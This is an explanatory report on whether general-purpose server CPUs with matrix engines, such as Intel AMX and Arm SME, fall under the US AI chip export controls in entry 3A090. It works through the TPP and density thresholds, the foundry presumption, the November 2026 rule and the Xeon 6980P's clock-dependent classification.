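# Will growing matrix throughput bring general-purpose CPUs under AI chip export controls?

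## What do AI chip controls measure, and what is a matrix engine in a CPU?

AI chip export controls are United States rules that require companies to get a government licence before sending certain high-performance processors to certain countries. Their main targets are AI chips, meaning graphics processing units (GPUs) and other accelerators built mainly for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. The rules identify these chips mostly by theoretical peak performance, the most arithmetic a chip could do in a second, rather than by name. CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run a computer's operating system and ordinary programs, used to fall far below the controlled level. CPU designers have since started adding hardware that multiplies matrices, which has raised CPUs' theoretical peak. Whether ordinary CPUs end up under rules meant for AI chips depends first on how regulators calculate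 peak performance and on what the new hardware does.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls. It keeps the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of goods, software and technology. Each entry has a short code, a technical description of the products it covers, and a set of destinations for which the exporter needs a licence. Entry 3A090 covers advanced computing chips. The 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical goods. Chips in paragraph a of the entry face stricter controls than those in paragraph b. Paragraph c covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in most large AI chips.

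The controls date from October 2022. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) revised them and restated the reason for them: advanced chips and supercomputers help states develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and AI models trained on those chips can improve the design and use of all of these. BIS was concerned with China, which it said wants such models so that its military can overtake those of the United States and its partners. The latest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), adds concerns about cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. All of these concerns are about what someone could do with a large amount of computing power, which an exporter cannot tell from a single chip. The controls therefore use arithmetic throughput as a proxy,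 which has the advantage that anyone can calculate it from the chip's datasheet.

### Counting multiply-accumulates

Most of a neural network's running time goes to one operation, the multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total (D = A × B + C). Matrix multiplication consists entirely of these operations. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes a billion of them.

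BIS builds its main measure, total processing performance (TPP), on that operation. The definition stands in the full text of entry 3A090 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts a multiply-accumulate as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. 2 × MacTOPS therefore usually matches the figure a manufacturer prints as TOPS or FLOPS (trillions of operations per second, on whole numbers or on floating-point numbers). The bit length is that of the numbers being multiplied, or the larger bit length if they differ. In BIS's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit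 numbers, or with 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

Multiplying by the bit length keeps the measure roughly the same across number formats. Hardware that handles 16-bit numbers can often handle twice as many 8-bit ones in the same time, so a measure that ignored bit length would often double when a designer added a narrower format.

The H100, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832. At 16 bits, the rate halves to about 989 trillion, so the TPP is almost the same. At 64 bits, the format for scientific simulation, the rate is about 67 trillion and the TPP is only about 4,288. The controls use the highest result across formats, so the H100 is rated at about 15,832.

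Nvidia's brochure gives a higher figure for the H100, 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure assumes sparsity, which lets the chip skip multiplications by zero when the zeros fall in a set pattern. BIS counts only operations on dense matrices, where the chip performs every multiplication, so the headline number on a datasheet can be twice the one BIS uses.

BIS adds up the TPP of every processing unit on the chip, so a processor with a hundred identical cores has a hundred times the TPP of one core, whether or not any program ever keeps all hundred busy. The rate used to calculate TPP is also a theoretical maximum. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, such a peak in a CPU assumes proper cooling, all the data already in registers (the small storage slots inside a core), no waiting for main memory, and no operation that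 depends on the result of another. Real programs seldom come close to this peak. TPP has no term for memory, although AI work often waits on memory, and two chips with the same TPP can differ widely in how much work they get done.

### The thresholds

If BIS limited only TPP, a buyer could get around the limit by wiring together several small chips that each fall under it. BIS therefore also measures performance density, which is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, the raised or wrapped-around kind that manufacturers use in all their leading processes. The H100 has a die area of 814 square millimetres and a performance density of about 19.4.

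The two measures together define the tiers.

| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The H100 exceeds both the TPP and the density thresholds in paragraph a by a factor of more than three. For chips with a lower TPP, die size can determine which tier applies. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 on a 300-square-millimetre die has a density of 6.7, which puts it in the strict tier, paragraph a. With the same TPP on a 500-square-millimetre die, its density would be 4.0, which puts it in the lighter tier. At 800 square millimetres, its density would be 2.5, and it would fall outside both tiers.

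This calculation favours CPUs, but only up to a TPP of 4,800, above which density is irrelevant. Much of a CPU's silicon is used for things other than multiplication, and a large server CPU often combines several dies in one package, some of which only handle memory and input and output. If those dies use non-planar transistors, their area also counts, which lowers the density.

These figures remain in force after BIS amended the chip controls again on 19 November 2026. None of the changes listed in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) alters the TPP formula, the density formula or the thresholds in the table. BIS formally withdrew most of the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide. The earlier requirements still apply to China, other countries under US arms embargoes and further groups of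 countries, and now also to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. BIS also tightened the rules for chip factories and packagers, and created a new control on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

If anything, BIS now relies more heavily on TPP. The new data-centre control applies once a Chinese-headquartered customer has access to more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to about 758 H100s. Earlier in the year, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) relaxed its licensing policy for some chips bound for China, it took its definition of TPP from the same technical note to 3A090.

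### "Designed or marketed for use in datacenters"

In a note to the entry, the Bureau of Industry and Security exempts chips that are not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters", provided their TPP is below 4,800. The density limits alone would cover many gaming GPUs, because they do the same kind of arithmetic as AI chips and fit a lot of it into a small die.

The only threshold that matters for a chip sold for desktops, laptops or phones is therefore 4,800, while the first threshold for a data-centre chip is 1,600. Two processors with nearly the same circuits may thus differ threefold in permitted throughput, partly because of how the maker advertises them.

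The condition also affects which controlled chips may qualify for Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), a licence exception that lets an exporter ship some chips after giving BIS notice. A consumer chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under paragraph a but may still qualify. Data-centre chips may qualify if they fall under paragraph b, but not if they fall under paragraph a. Server CPUs are designed and advertised for data centres, so the exemption doesn't cover them, and their calculated performance has to stay under the limits.

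### What a CPU core is for

A CPU core is designed to finish each instruction in a program quickly. Ordinary programs are full of decisions (if the password is wrong, show an error) and steps that need the result of the step before. To run them quickly, the core predicts which way a decision will go, starts later instructions while earlier ones wait, and keeps recently used data nearby in caches. The circuits for all this take up space on the chip, and the part of the core that does arithmetic can be quite small.

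A GPU designer makes the opposite trade-off. Each of the GPU's processing blocks is slow and handles decisions in code poorly, but there are many blocks, and each applies the same instruction to many numbers at once. The H100 has 132 of them. They contain units that Nvidia calls tensor cores, which multiply small matrices directly in hardware and provide almost all of the chip's 15,832 TPP.

For years, CPU designers left matrix computation to GPUs. In AI systems, a single CPU often coordinates four or more AI chips and does little of the heavy computation itself. CSET gives two reasons why designers began to want matrix hardware in CPUs. Moving data between chips takes time, which matters most when a trained model is responding to a user. Code that uses a separate AI chip is also harder to write than code that runs only on the CPU. If the model is small enough, it may be simpler to run it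 on the CPU, where the data already is.

CPUs have long had vector units, which apply one instruction to a row of numbers. Intel's AVX-512 instructions, for example, work on registers 512 bits wide, enough for sixteen 32-bit numbers or sixty-four 8-bit ones. A matrix engine is a block inside the processor that works on grids of numbers instead of rows. It multiplies two small matrices, or tiles, in hardware.

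### Multiplying one tile

A two-by-two case is enough to show how. Let tile A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and tile B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Each cell of the result combines one row of A with one column of B:

- Top left: 1 × 5 = 5, then 5 + 2 × 7 = 19.
- Top right: 1 × 6 = 6, then 6 + 2 × 8 = 22.
- Bottom left: 3 × 5 = 15, then 15 + 4 × 7 = 43.
- Bottom right: 3 × 6 = 18, then 18 + 4 × 8 = 50.

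That makes four cells with two multiply-accumulates each, eight in all. A core with only basic arithmetic would do them one by one, fetching numbers as it went. No cell depends on any other, so hardware with enough multipliers can work on all four at once. Each number is also used twice. The 1 in the corner of A, for example, is used for both cells of the top row. Larger tiles allow more reuse, which is much of the appeal of matrix hardware, because fetching a number often takes more time and energy than multiplying it.

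The matrices used in practice are far bigger than any tile, so software cuts them into tile-sized pieces, multiplies the pieces in pairs, and adds each product to the running total for its part of the result.

### Intel's AMX

Intel's version, Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), first shipped in its Xeon server CPUs in 2023. Every core has its own matrix engine and eight tile registers. Each register is a two-dimensional storage slot that holds up to 16 rows of 64 bytes, or one kilobyte.

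To multiply matrices of 8-bit numbers, a program first sets the shape of the tiles and clears one register to hold the result. It loads a piece of the first matrix, 16 rows by 64 columns, into a second register, and a piece of the other matrix, 64 rows by 16 columns, into a third. One instruction then multiplies the two pieces and adds the product to the result register, a grid of 16 by 16 cells. Each cell is 32 bits wide because sums of many 8-bit products would soon overflow a narrower one. The program loads the next pair of pieces and repeats the instruction until that part of the answer is complete, and only then writes it to memory.

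Each of the 256 cells takes in 64 products, so the single instruction performs 16,384 multiply-accumulates. The engine can start a new instruction every 16 clock cycles, so it performs up to 1,024 per cycle. The vector units in the same core perform up to 128. AMX therefore raises the core's peak rate eightfold without a higher clock speed or more cores.

TPP rises by the same factor. At a clock speed of one gigahertz (a billion cycles per second), a core with AMX performs 1.024 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, and 2 × 1.024 × 8 gives a TPP of about 16.4. With the vector units alone, it would be about 2. At the AMX rate, 49 cores running at two gigahertz are enough to reach a TPP of 1,600. Each of the H100's 132 blocks performs 4,096 dense 8-bit multiply-accumulates per cycle. One AMX core performs a quarter as many, even though CPUs of this kind mostly run databases and web servers.

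### Arm's SME

Arm, the British company whose designs and instruction set are in nearly all phones and a growing share of servers, has the Scalable Matrix Extension (SME). SME does the same arithmetic as the example above, but in a different order. Instead of finishing one cell at a time, it uses outer products. It multiplies every number in a column of A by every number in a row of B, then adds the grid of products to the result.

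In the two-by-two case, the first column of A is (1, 3) and the first row of B is (5, 6). Their outer product has the rows (5, 6) and (15, 18). The second column of A, (2, 4), and the second row of B, (7, 8), give the rows (14, 16) and (28, 32). Adding the two grids gives (19, 22) and (43, 50), the same result as before, with the same eight multiply-accumulates.

The method does a lot of arithmetic on very little input. With 512-bit vectors, two rows of sixteen 32-bit numbers yield 256 products. With 8-bit numbers, each position in the vector holds four numbers, each cell adds up four products at once, and one instruction performs 1,024 multiply-accumulates. "Scalable" means that Arm lets the chip designer choose the vector length, from 128 to 2,048 bits. Because the grid is square, doubling the length quadruples the arithmetic in each instruction. A designer could therefore raise TPP substantially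 without adding a core, given enough chip area and power.

Repeating an engine of that size in every core would take a lot of chip area, so designers often build one SME unit for several cores to share. In Apple's M4 chip of 2024, for example, a cluster of cores sends its matrix instructions to a single unit. Sharing makes a large difference to the TPP because BIS adds up processing units, and a shared unit has one peak rate however many cores use it. Counting it once per core would overstate the chip's throughput several times over. With AMX, each core has its own unit, so the total is multiplied by the number of cores.

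The two designs have also gone to different markets so far. The best-known SME chips are for phones, tablets and laptops, where 3A090 does not cover a processor with a TPP below 4,800. AMX is in the Xeon line for data-centre servers, where the TPP thresholds of 1,600 and 2,400 apply.

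## Do the present rules already cover CPUs?

Read literally, the present rules already cover CPUs. Entry 3A090 applies to any chip that has one or more digital processing units and meets the performance thresholds. A CPU core is a digital processing unit, and the entry has no exemption for general-purpose processors. A server CPU with a TPP of 5,000 therefore needs a licence for export to China, just as a GPU with the same TPP does.

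The doubt arises because the examples of chips that BIS listed alongside the thresholds don't include CPUs, which every data centre uses. The list names GPUs, tensor processing units (accelerators built for neural networks), application-specific chips and several others. As CSET pointed out, BIS did name CPUs in the list for another entry, 3A991.p, which it updated at the same time. That entry is an anti-terrorism control on a much broader range of slower chips, and most commercial sales to China under it need no licence.

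A lawyer for a CPU maker could argue that if the drafters named CPUs in one list and left them out of the other, they did so on purpose, and 3A090 therefore does not cover CPUs.

But a list of examples doesn't limit the entry it illustrates. CPUs were also an obvious example to include in 3A991.p, because server CPUs fell under that entry. BIS set its limits in October 2022 at 8 trillion operations per second, or 150 gigabytes per second of traffic with chips other than memory, according to Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls*. Sixteen Intel cores at two gigahertz reach the first limit with their vector units alone, but their TPP is about 66, while the lowest threshold in 3A090 is now 1,600.

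CSET offers two explanations for the omission. BIS may not have meant to control CPUs, or it may not have expected them to reach the thresholds for some years. The second seems more likely given the size of the gap. It is also worse for CPU makers, because omitting CPUs for being too slow would not mean that BIS had decided to exempt fast ones. CSET itself concludes that BIS probably did not intend to control CPUs, but that the regulation as written covers any CPU above the thresholds.

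Classifying a CPU under another entry doesn't exempt it from the chip controls either. Server CPUs have built-in encryption instructions, so they can fall under the control list's entries for encryption products, such as 5A992. But BIS extended the chip controls to products in those entries that also meet the 3A090 thresholds, and now lists those products in separate paragraphs ending in ".z".

### CSET's count

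To compare the thresholds with real products, CSET collected data on more than 900 AI chip products, a category that it says includes CPUs that speed up AI work. It looked at each chip's total processing performance (TPP), its performance density and whether the maker designed or marketed it for data centres. It prioritised checking chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more.

Thirteen of Intel's Xeon data-centre CPUs appeared to be eligible for NAC, the licence exception that requires notice to BIS. Tesla's D1 and three versions of Prodigy, a CPU from the start-up Tachyum, appeared to need a full licence for China.

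Those four are the weaker evidence, even though they fall in the stricter tier. CSET took Prodigy's throughput from Tachyum's own figures, so the three Prodigy results are only as reliable as those figures. CSET lists Tesla's D1 with the CPUs, but Tesla designed it for an AI chip's work, training the neural networks behind its driving software, so few people would be surprised to find it under AI chip controls.

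The 13 Xeons matter more, because Intel sells them for ordinary servers. CPU makers rarely publish a figure for trillions of operations per second, so CSET calculated it by multiplying each core's operations per cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. BIS has never specified which clock speed to use. CSET could not calculate the performance density of some chips in its table because it could not find their die area.

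The analysis dates from 2024 or the first days of 2025. It describes Intel's fifth-generation Xeons as recent and refers to a screening rule for chip factories as current, although BIS replaced that rule in January 2025. CSET expected the share of CPUs above the thresholds to grow in later years, so its count of 13 is a poor guide to today's number.

### How Intel, BIS and Nvidia treat the question

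CSET compiled its table from datasheets and news articles, and it warns companies not to use the table for compliance. Exporters normally classify their own products. Intel knows its exact die areas and may use a different clock speed, and a small difference in either could change the classification of a Xeon close to 1,600. CSET's count of thirteen apparently controlled Xeons is therefore an outside estimate, and Intel's own count may be lower.

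BIS could settle the matter with a paragraph of guidance. When CSET wrote, BIS had not said whether it wanted the controls to apply to general-purpose processors, and it doesn't appear to have said so since. In January 2025 it added notes to 3A090 and discussed advanced logic chips at length, but didn't treat CPUs separately. In April 2026 it amended the entry again, but only to change a date. None of the main changes that Morrison Foerster lists for November 2026 concerns CPUs. This silence is weak evidence of what BIS wants, but it leaves an exporter who wants to ship a fast CPU without a licence with only the omission of CPUs from a list of examples to rely on.

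Nvidia, for one, has been trying to sell its new server CPU in China. The CPU, called Vera, uses Arm's instruction set and is for AI data centres. In June 2026, Nvidia told Chinese customers that they could begin placing orders and that Vera could be available as early as August, according to three people who spoke to Reuters (summarised in China Economic Review, *Nvidia rolls out Vera CPUs for Chinese market*, 2026). *Nvidia preps to sell its Vera CPUs into China* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese cloud companies were already testing more than 300 Vera servers outside China.

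Nvidia had good reason to try selling a CPU in China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said that its share of the Chinese market had fallen to practically zero. Washington had allowed some Chinese companies to buy the H200, a later relative of the H100, but Nvidia had not delivered any, partly because the Chinese authorities were wary of foreign chips. PCWPlus.hu's *Az Nvidia új processzorral térne vissza Kínába*, which relays these points from Reuters, adds that Vera may start from a different position because it is a CPU rather than a graphics accelerator.

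That may well be right commercially, but 3A090 does not exempt CPUs, and Vera is subject to the same thresholds as a data-centre GPU. The simplest explanation for Nvidia's offer is that the company calculated a figure for Vera that falls outside both tiers, though it could also have been counting on NAC or a licence. Nvidia's willingness to take orders therefore doesn't show that CPUs are exempt, or that anyone at BIS told the company they were. Mitchell (2026), in *Nvidia begins shipping Vera CPU for AI data centres*, reported on 2 September that deliveries had begun, but that doesn't show that any went to China.

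### The foundry presumption

A CPU can also fall under the controls without anyone calculating its TPP. Most chip designers own no factory and send their designs to a foundry, such as TSMC in Taiwan or Samsung in South Korea, which makes the dies. The foundry or a specialist packaging company then packages the chip. Whoever ships it across a border has to know whether it is controlled.

BIS used to tell foundries to treat a chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors as a warning sign. CSET objected that this sign was of little use for CPUs, because very few have HBM, and recommended one that did not depend on HBM.

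In its January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reported that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could meet the 3A090 thresholds. It also found that a foundry may struggle to work out a chip's performance from the design file, and that some contracts could prevent the foundry from analysing the file. A customer could also order a modest-looking die from a foundry and have another company package it into a product above the thresholds. BIS therefore chose criteria that a foundry could verify for itself, namely the manufacturing process and the number of transistors.

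The result is the foundry presumption, which applies when a foundry or packager exports a logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, or with non-planar transistors. BIS presumes that such a chip belongs in 3A090.a, the stricter tier, and that it was designed or marketed for data centres. Every modern server CPU meets these criteria. So do the processors in new phones and laptops, which are therefore treated as data-centre chips unless the presumption is overcome.

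The January 2025 rule provided three ways out:

1. The designer is on BIS's list of approved designers, or meets the conditions for an "authorised" one.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under US arms embargoes (a group that includes China), and attests that the transistor count is below a limit.
3. A packaging company on BIS's approved list does the packaging and attests the same.

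The limit rises over time for chips without HBM, and so for nearly all CPUs.

| Date of shipment | Limit with HBM | Limit without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2029 onwards | 30 billion | 40 billion |

BIS's explanation of the rule omits 2028, when the 35 billion presumably still applies.

The exporter estimates a package's transistor count by multiplying each die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding the results. On a process that fits 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a package reaches 30 billion with 300 square millimetres of silicon and 40 billion with 400. The estimate stays the same even if the designer filled much of that area with something less dense.

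A large die helps keep a CPU below the performance density thresholds but makes it more likely to exceed the transistor limit. A data-centre CPU with a TPP of 2,000 and an 800-square-millimetre die falls outside both tiers of 3A090. But on the same process, a die of that size has an estimated 80 billion transistors, twice the 2029 limit. A CPU of the same size with no matrix engine and a TPP of 100 would also exceed the limit, because the limit doesn't depend on TPP.

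Newer processes make this worse. At 150 million transistors per square millimetre, a chip reaches even the 40 billion limit at about 267 square millimetres, less than the 300 that the older process allows under today's limit. A designer who moves to a denser process and keeps the die the same size can therefore exceed the limit despite the scheduled increases.

BIS reasons that a chip below the limit is very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip. Even if this is true, it doesn't mean that a chip above the limit probably is one. Big server CPUs, for example, are above the limit but aren't advanced AI chips.

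Most of the large American CPU makers can ignore the transistor count because they are approved designers. BIS's initial list of 33 approved designers includes Intel, AMD, Nvidia, Apple, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, IBM and Tesla. It does not include Tachyum or Ampere, which designs Arm-based server CPUs. Approval removes only the presumption, so an approved designer still has to calculate its chip's TPP and density and classify it accordingly.

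A designer that isn't on the list can count as authorised if it is headquartered in Taiwan or one of a group of countries that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) trusts, and has no parent company in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. It must also give the foundry information about itself, which the foundry passes on to BIS. This status was due to become temporary on 13 April 2026. Six days earlier, *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (BIS, 2026) moved the change to 31 December 2026. After that, a designer counts as authorised only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days. BIS expected the extension to result in about 20 more approved designers.

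### Which designers lost the transistor exceptions

On 19 November 2026, BIS closed the second and third ways out for some designers. According to 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a report in the South Korean electronics newspaper ETNews, the change applies to designers that are located in a country of concern, such as China or Russia, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there. The same applies to the five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, that the November rule added to the licence requirement. These designers can no longer rely on an attestation about transistors and must be approved or authorised.

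BIS was concerned that a Chinese company could set up a front company in South-East Asia, split an AI chip into pieces that each stayed below 30 billion transistors, and have a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make them. According to 이, smaller designers without approved status had been the main users of the exceptions, and Korean companies may now lose some of that business. Six of the 24 packagers on BIS's approved list are Korean.

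A Chinese designer's CPU can now need a licence even if it is below the transistor limit. Suppose a company in Shanghai orders a server CPU from a Taiwanese foundry. The CPU has no matrix engine and an estimated 20 billion transistors, and the foundry packages it in Taiwan. Before 19 November, the foundry could overcome the presumption by attesting that the count was below 30 billion. That attestation now has no effect because the designer is in China. If the eligibility terms of January 2025 still stand, the company can't get approval or authorised status either, since they exclude any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country. The CPU is therefore still presumed to be a 3A090.a chip, and the foundry needs a licence to ship it to Shanghai.

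For designers in that position, the rules now cover almost every CPU made abroad on an advanced process, however slow. An Intel or AMD CPU for the same customer is still controlled only if it meets the performance thresholds. As a result, an American CPU can be easier to ship to China than a slower Chinese one made at a foreign foundry.

A designer in Singapore or Malaysia with no Chinese owner has lost the same two exceptions, but it can apply for approval. Sales to its customers may also need a licence, because the requirement for the five added countries exempts only recipients that are headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is. A server CPU in 3A090 is now harder to sell to a Singaporean cloud company, while one just below the thresholds is unaffected.

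### The data-centre limit

The other major part of the November rule deals with rented computing power. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). On that view, a Chinese company could use chips in a Malaysian data centre even if shipping those chips to China required a licence.

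An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that controlled chips are going to a data centre that will give companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. Data centres that share work over a network as a single system count together towards this limit. The licence requirement also applies if the operator starts to provide such access after the chips have arrived. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their users.

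Exporters who apply for a licence must sum the TPP of every chip, according to the regulations that CustomsMobile reproduces, and the data-centre limit presumably works the same way. That limit applies only to totals above 12,000,000, so exceeding it takes 758 H100s, or 2,501 CPUs with a TPP of exactly 4,800 each.

This sum includes only classified items: chips in 3A090 (apart from HBM), computers in the companion entry 4A090, and the .z products. A CPU with a TPP of 2,000 and a 500-square-millimetre die is in the lighter tier of 3A090, so 6,001 of them exceed the limit. A CPU with the same TPP and an 800-square-millimetre die is outside both tiers. An operator could rent 100,000 of these larger CPUs to a Chinese company, a theoretical total of 200 million TPP, and the sum would be zero.

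Classification has much less effect where CPUs only support AI chips. If a data centre has one CPU for every four H100s and each CPU counts at 4,800, the operator can provide 704 H100s within the limit instead of 757, a reduction of 7 percent.

The same question applies to the Vera servers that Chinese companies were testing overseas. If Vera is not a classified item, they add nothing to the total. If each server held two Veras and each Vera counted at 4,800 TPP (an assumption, not Nvidia's figure), 300 servers would total 2.88 million TPP, about a quarter of the limit. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up TPP as key issues for companies to raise.

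## How close are today's CPUs to the thresholds?

Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P, a server CPU released in 2024, has a TPP of about 4,194 or 6,711, depending on which advertised clock speed the exporter uses to calculate it. The 4,800 threshold falls between the two. Server CPUs without a matrix engine are far below it. AMD's 192-core EPYC 9965, for example, stays under 1,600 even at its highest clock speed.

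### Cores, clock speed and operations per cycle

If every core in a CPU has the same hardware, its TPP breaks down into four numbers:

TPP = cores × clock speed in gigahertz × operations per core per cycle × bit length ÷ 1,000

Multiplications and additions are counted as separate operations, so the third number already includes the factor of 2 in BIS's formula. Dividing by 1,000 converts billions of operations per second to trillions.

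Any datasheet lists the number of cores and the clock speed, but the operations per cycle take more care to establish. In a brochure for the first Xeons with AMX, Intel (2022) gives 2,048 8-bit operations per core per cycle. This figure already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, since the instruction timings in the Intel optimisation manual work out at 1,024 multiply-accumulates per cycle. A footnote in the brochure calls the operations "matrix multiply + accumulate operations", which could lead a reader to double the figure by mistake.

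Each AMX core therefore adds 2,048 × 8 ÷ 1,000 = 16.384 TPP for every gigahertz of clock speed. A CPU with AMX reaches a TPP of 4,800 at about 293 core-gigahertz (the number of cores multiplied by the clock speed in gigahertz), 2,400 at about 146 and 1,600 at about 98. Reaching 4,800 would take 100 cores running at 2.93 GHz, or 150 cores at 1.95 GHz.

The calculation gives the same answer for 16-bit numbers. The brochure lists 1,024 operations per cycle for BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format, and 1,024 × 16 equals 2,048 × 8. The products match because each row of a tile register holds 64 bytes, enough for sixty-four 8-bit numbers or thirty-two 16-bit ones, and the multiply instruction takes 16 cycles either way. Halving the bit length therefore doubles the number of operations. The vector units in the same family of chips also show this pattern, performing 256 operations per cycle on 8-bit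 numbers and 64 on 32-bit numbers. Both come to 2.048 TPP per gigahertz, an eighth of what AMX provides.

This pattern holds only for formats that a matrix engine supports. AMX doesn't multiply 64-bit numbers, so a Xeon uses its vector units instead, and its TPP at 64 bits is an eighth of its TPP at 8 bits. A designer could also add a 4-bit format that runs no faster than the 8-bit one. The TPP at 4 bits would then be half as high, but the chip's rating wouldn't change because BIS uses the highest result.

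### The Xeon 6980P

With 128 cores, the 6980P gains 2,097 TPP for every gigahertz. It reaches 4,800 at about 2.29 GHz.

*CPU Information*, a list of Xeon specifications from the server maker Supermicro, gives three clock speeds for the chip. The base clock, which the chip should sustain under an ordinary heavy load, is 2.0 GHz. The all-core turbo, the highest speed all the cores can reach together, is 3.2 GHz. The maximum turbo, which only a few cores can reach at once, is 3.9 GHz. The chip would reach the 4,800 threshold at a speed between the base clock and the all-core turbo.

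The same is true of the two chips below it in the range. Intel gives chips with fewer cores a higher clock speed, which makes up for some of the lost throughput. The 120-core 6979P has a TPP of 4,129 at its base clock and 6,291 at its all-core turbo, and the 96-core 6972P has 3,775 and 5,505.

But these three chips are at the top of the range. According to Intel, Xeon 6 packages also come with up to 86, 48 or 16 cores. An 86-core chip would need to run at 3.41 GHz to reach the 4,800 threshold, and a 48-core chip would need 6.1 GHz, which no server CPU comes close to.

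The 6980P's three advertised speeds don't apply when its matrix engines are busy, because matrix multiplication uses a lot of power and Intel sets lower clock limits for it. According to the manual, the maximum for AMX is usually lower than the one for AVX-512 vector instructions, which also have their own limit. KitGuru's *Intel's new Xeon 600 processors confirmed to clock up to 4.9GHz* reports the limits for a related 86-core workstation chip, the Xeon 698X. With ordinary code, it has a base clock of 2.0 GHz and can hold 3.0 GHz with all cores busy. With AMX, those speeds fall to 1.1 GHz and 2.0 GHz.

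If the 6980P slows down in the same proportions, its base clock under AMX is about 1.1 GHz and its all-core turbo is about 2.1 GHz. These are estimates, and the two chips have different power limits and core counts.

### Its die area and performance density

Below a TPP of 4,800, the chip's tier also depends on its performance density, which is calculated from die area. The die areas available for the 6980P are third-party estimates. SemiAccurate's *Intel Launches 8-Channel Granite Rapids as Xeon 6 6700/6500* (2025) describes the largest package in this family as three dies with CPU cores and two for input and output. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Accidentally Revealed a CPU, Then Pulled it From Public View* puts each core die at about 598 square millimetres. The person who made that estimate worked from a low-resolution photograph and admitted that the margin of error was large. The encyclopedia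 article *Granite Rapids* gives an estimate of 241 square millimetres for each input and output die.

Intel makes the input and output dies on an older process, Intel 7, but that process also uses non-planar transistors, so the dies' area counts. The total area is 3 × 598 + 2 × 241 = 2,276 square millimetres, nearly three times that of the H100.

| Clock speed used for the 6980P | GHz | TPP | Performance density | Tier of 3A090 |
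|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base under AMX (estimate) | 1.1 | 2,307 | 1.0 | neither |
| Advertised base | 2.0 | 4,194 | 1.8 | lighter |
| All-core turbo under AMX (estimate) | 2.13 | 4,474 | 2.0 | lighter |
| Advertised all-core turbo | 3.2 | 6,711 | 2.9 | stricter |
| Maximum turbo | 3.9 | 8,179 | 3.6 | stricter |

The same hardware can thus be in the stricter tier, the lighter tier or neither, depending on its clock speed. Given these areas, it is outside both tiers below about 1.74 GHz, in the lighter tier from there to 2.29 GHz, and in the stricter tier above that.

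An error in the die area matters only at the lower boundary. At the advertised base clock, the chip would leave the lighter tier if its total area were more than 2,621 square millimetres, 15 percent above the estimate. An error that large is possible because the photograph was so rough. To enter the stricter tier at that clock speed, the chip would need an area under about 710 square millimetres, which is implausible. At 3.2 GHz the area makes no difference, since the TPP alone is over the limit.

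The choice of clock also determines whether the chip counts towards the new data-centre limit of 12 million TPP. If each CPU counts as 6,711 TPP, an operator could give Chinese companies access to up to 1,788 of them without exceeding the limit. At the estimated AMX base clock, the CPUs wouldn't be classified items, so the operator could provide access to any number.

### Which clock speed should count?

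A technical note to 3A090 requires exporters to calculate the rate of multiply-accumulates at its "maximum value theoretically possible", as quoted by CSET. The note also assumes that this is the highest rate the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. For an AI chip, the manufacturer's advertised figure in trillions of operations per second usually settles the rate. CPU makers rarely advertise such a figure, so whoever calculates the rate has to choose a clock speed.

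The 6980P can't run all 128 cores at 3.9 GHz, the highest clock speed on its datasheet, within its 500-watt limit. The most literal reading of the rule supports using that speed, which gives a total processing performance of 8,179, more than the chip can reach within that limit.

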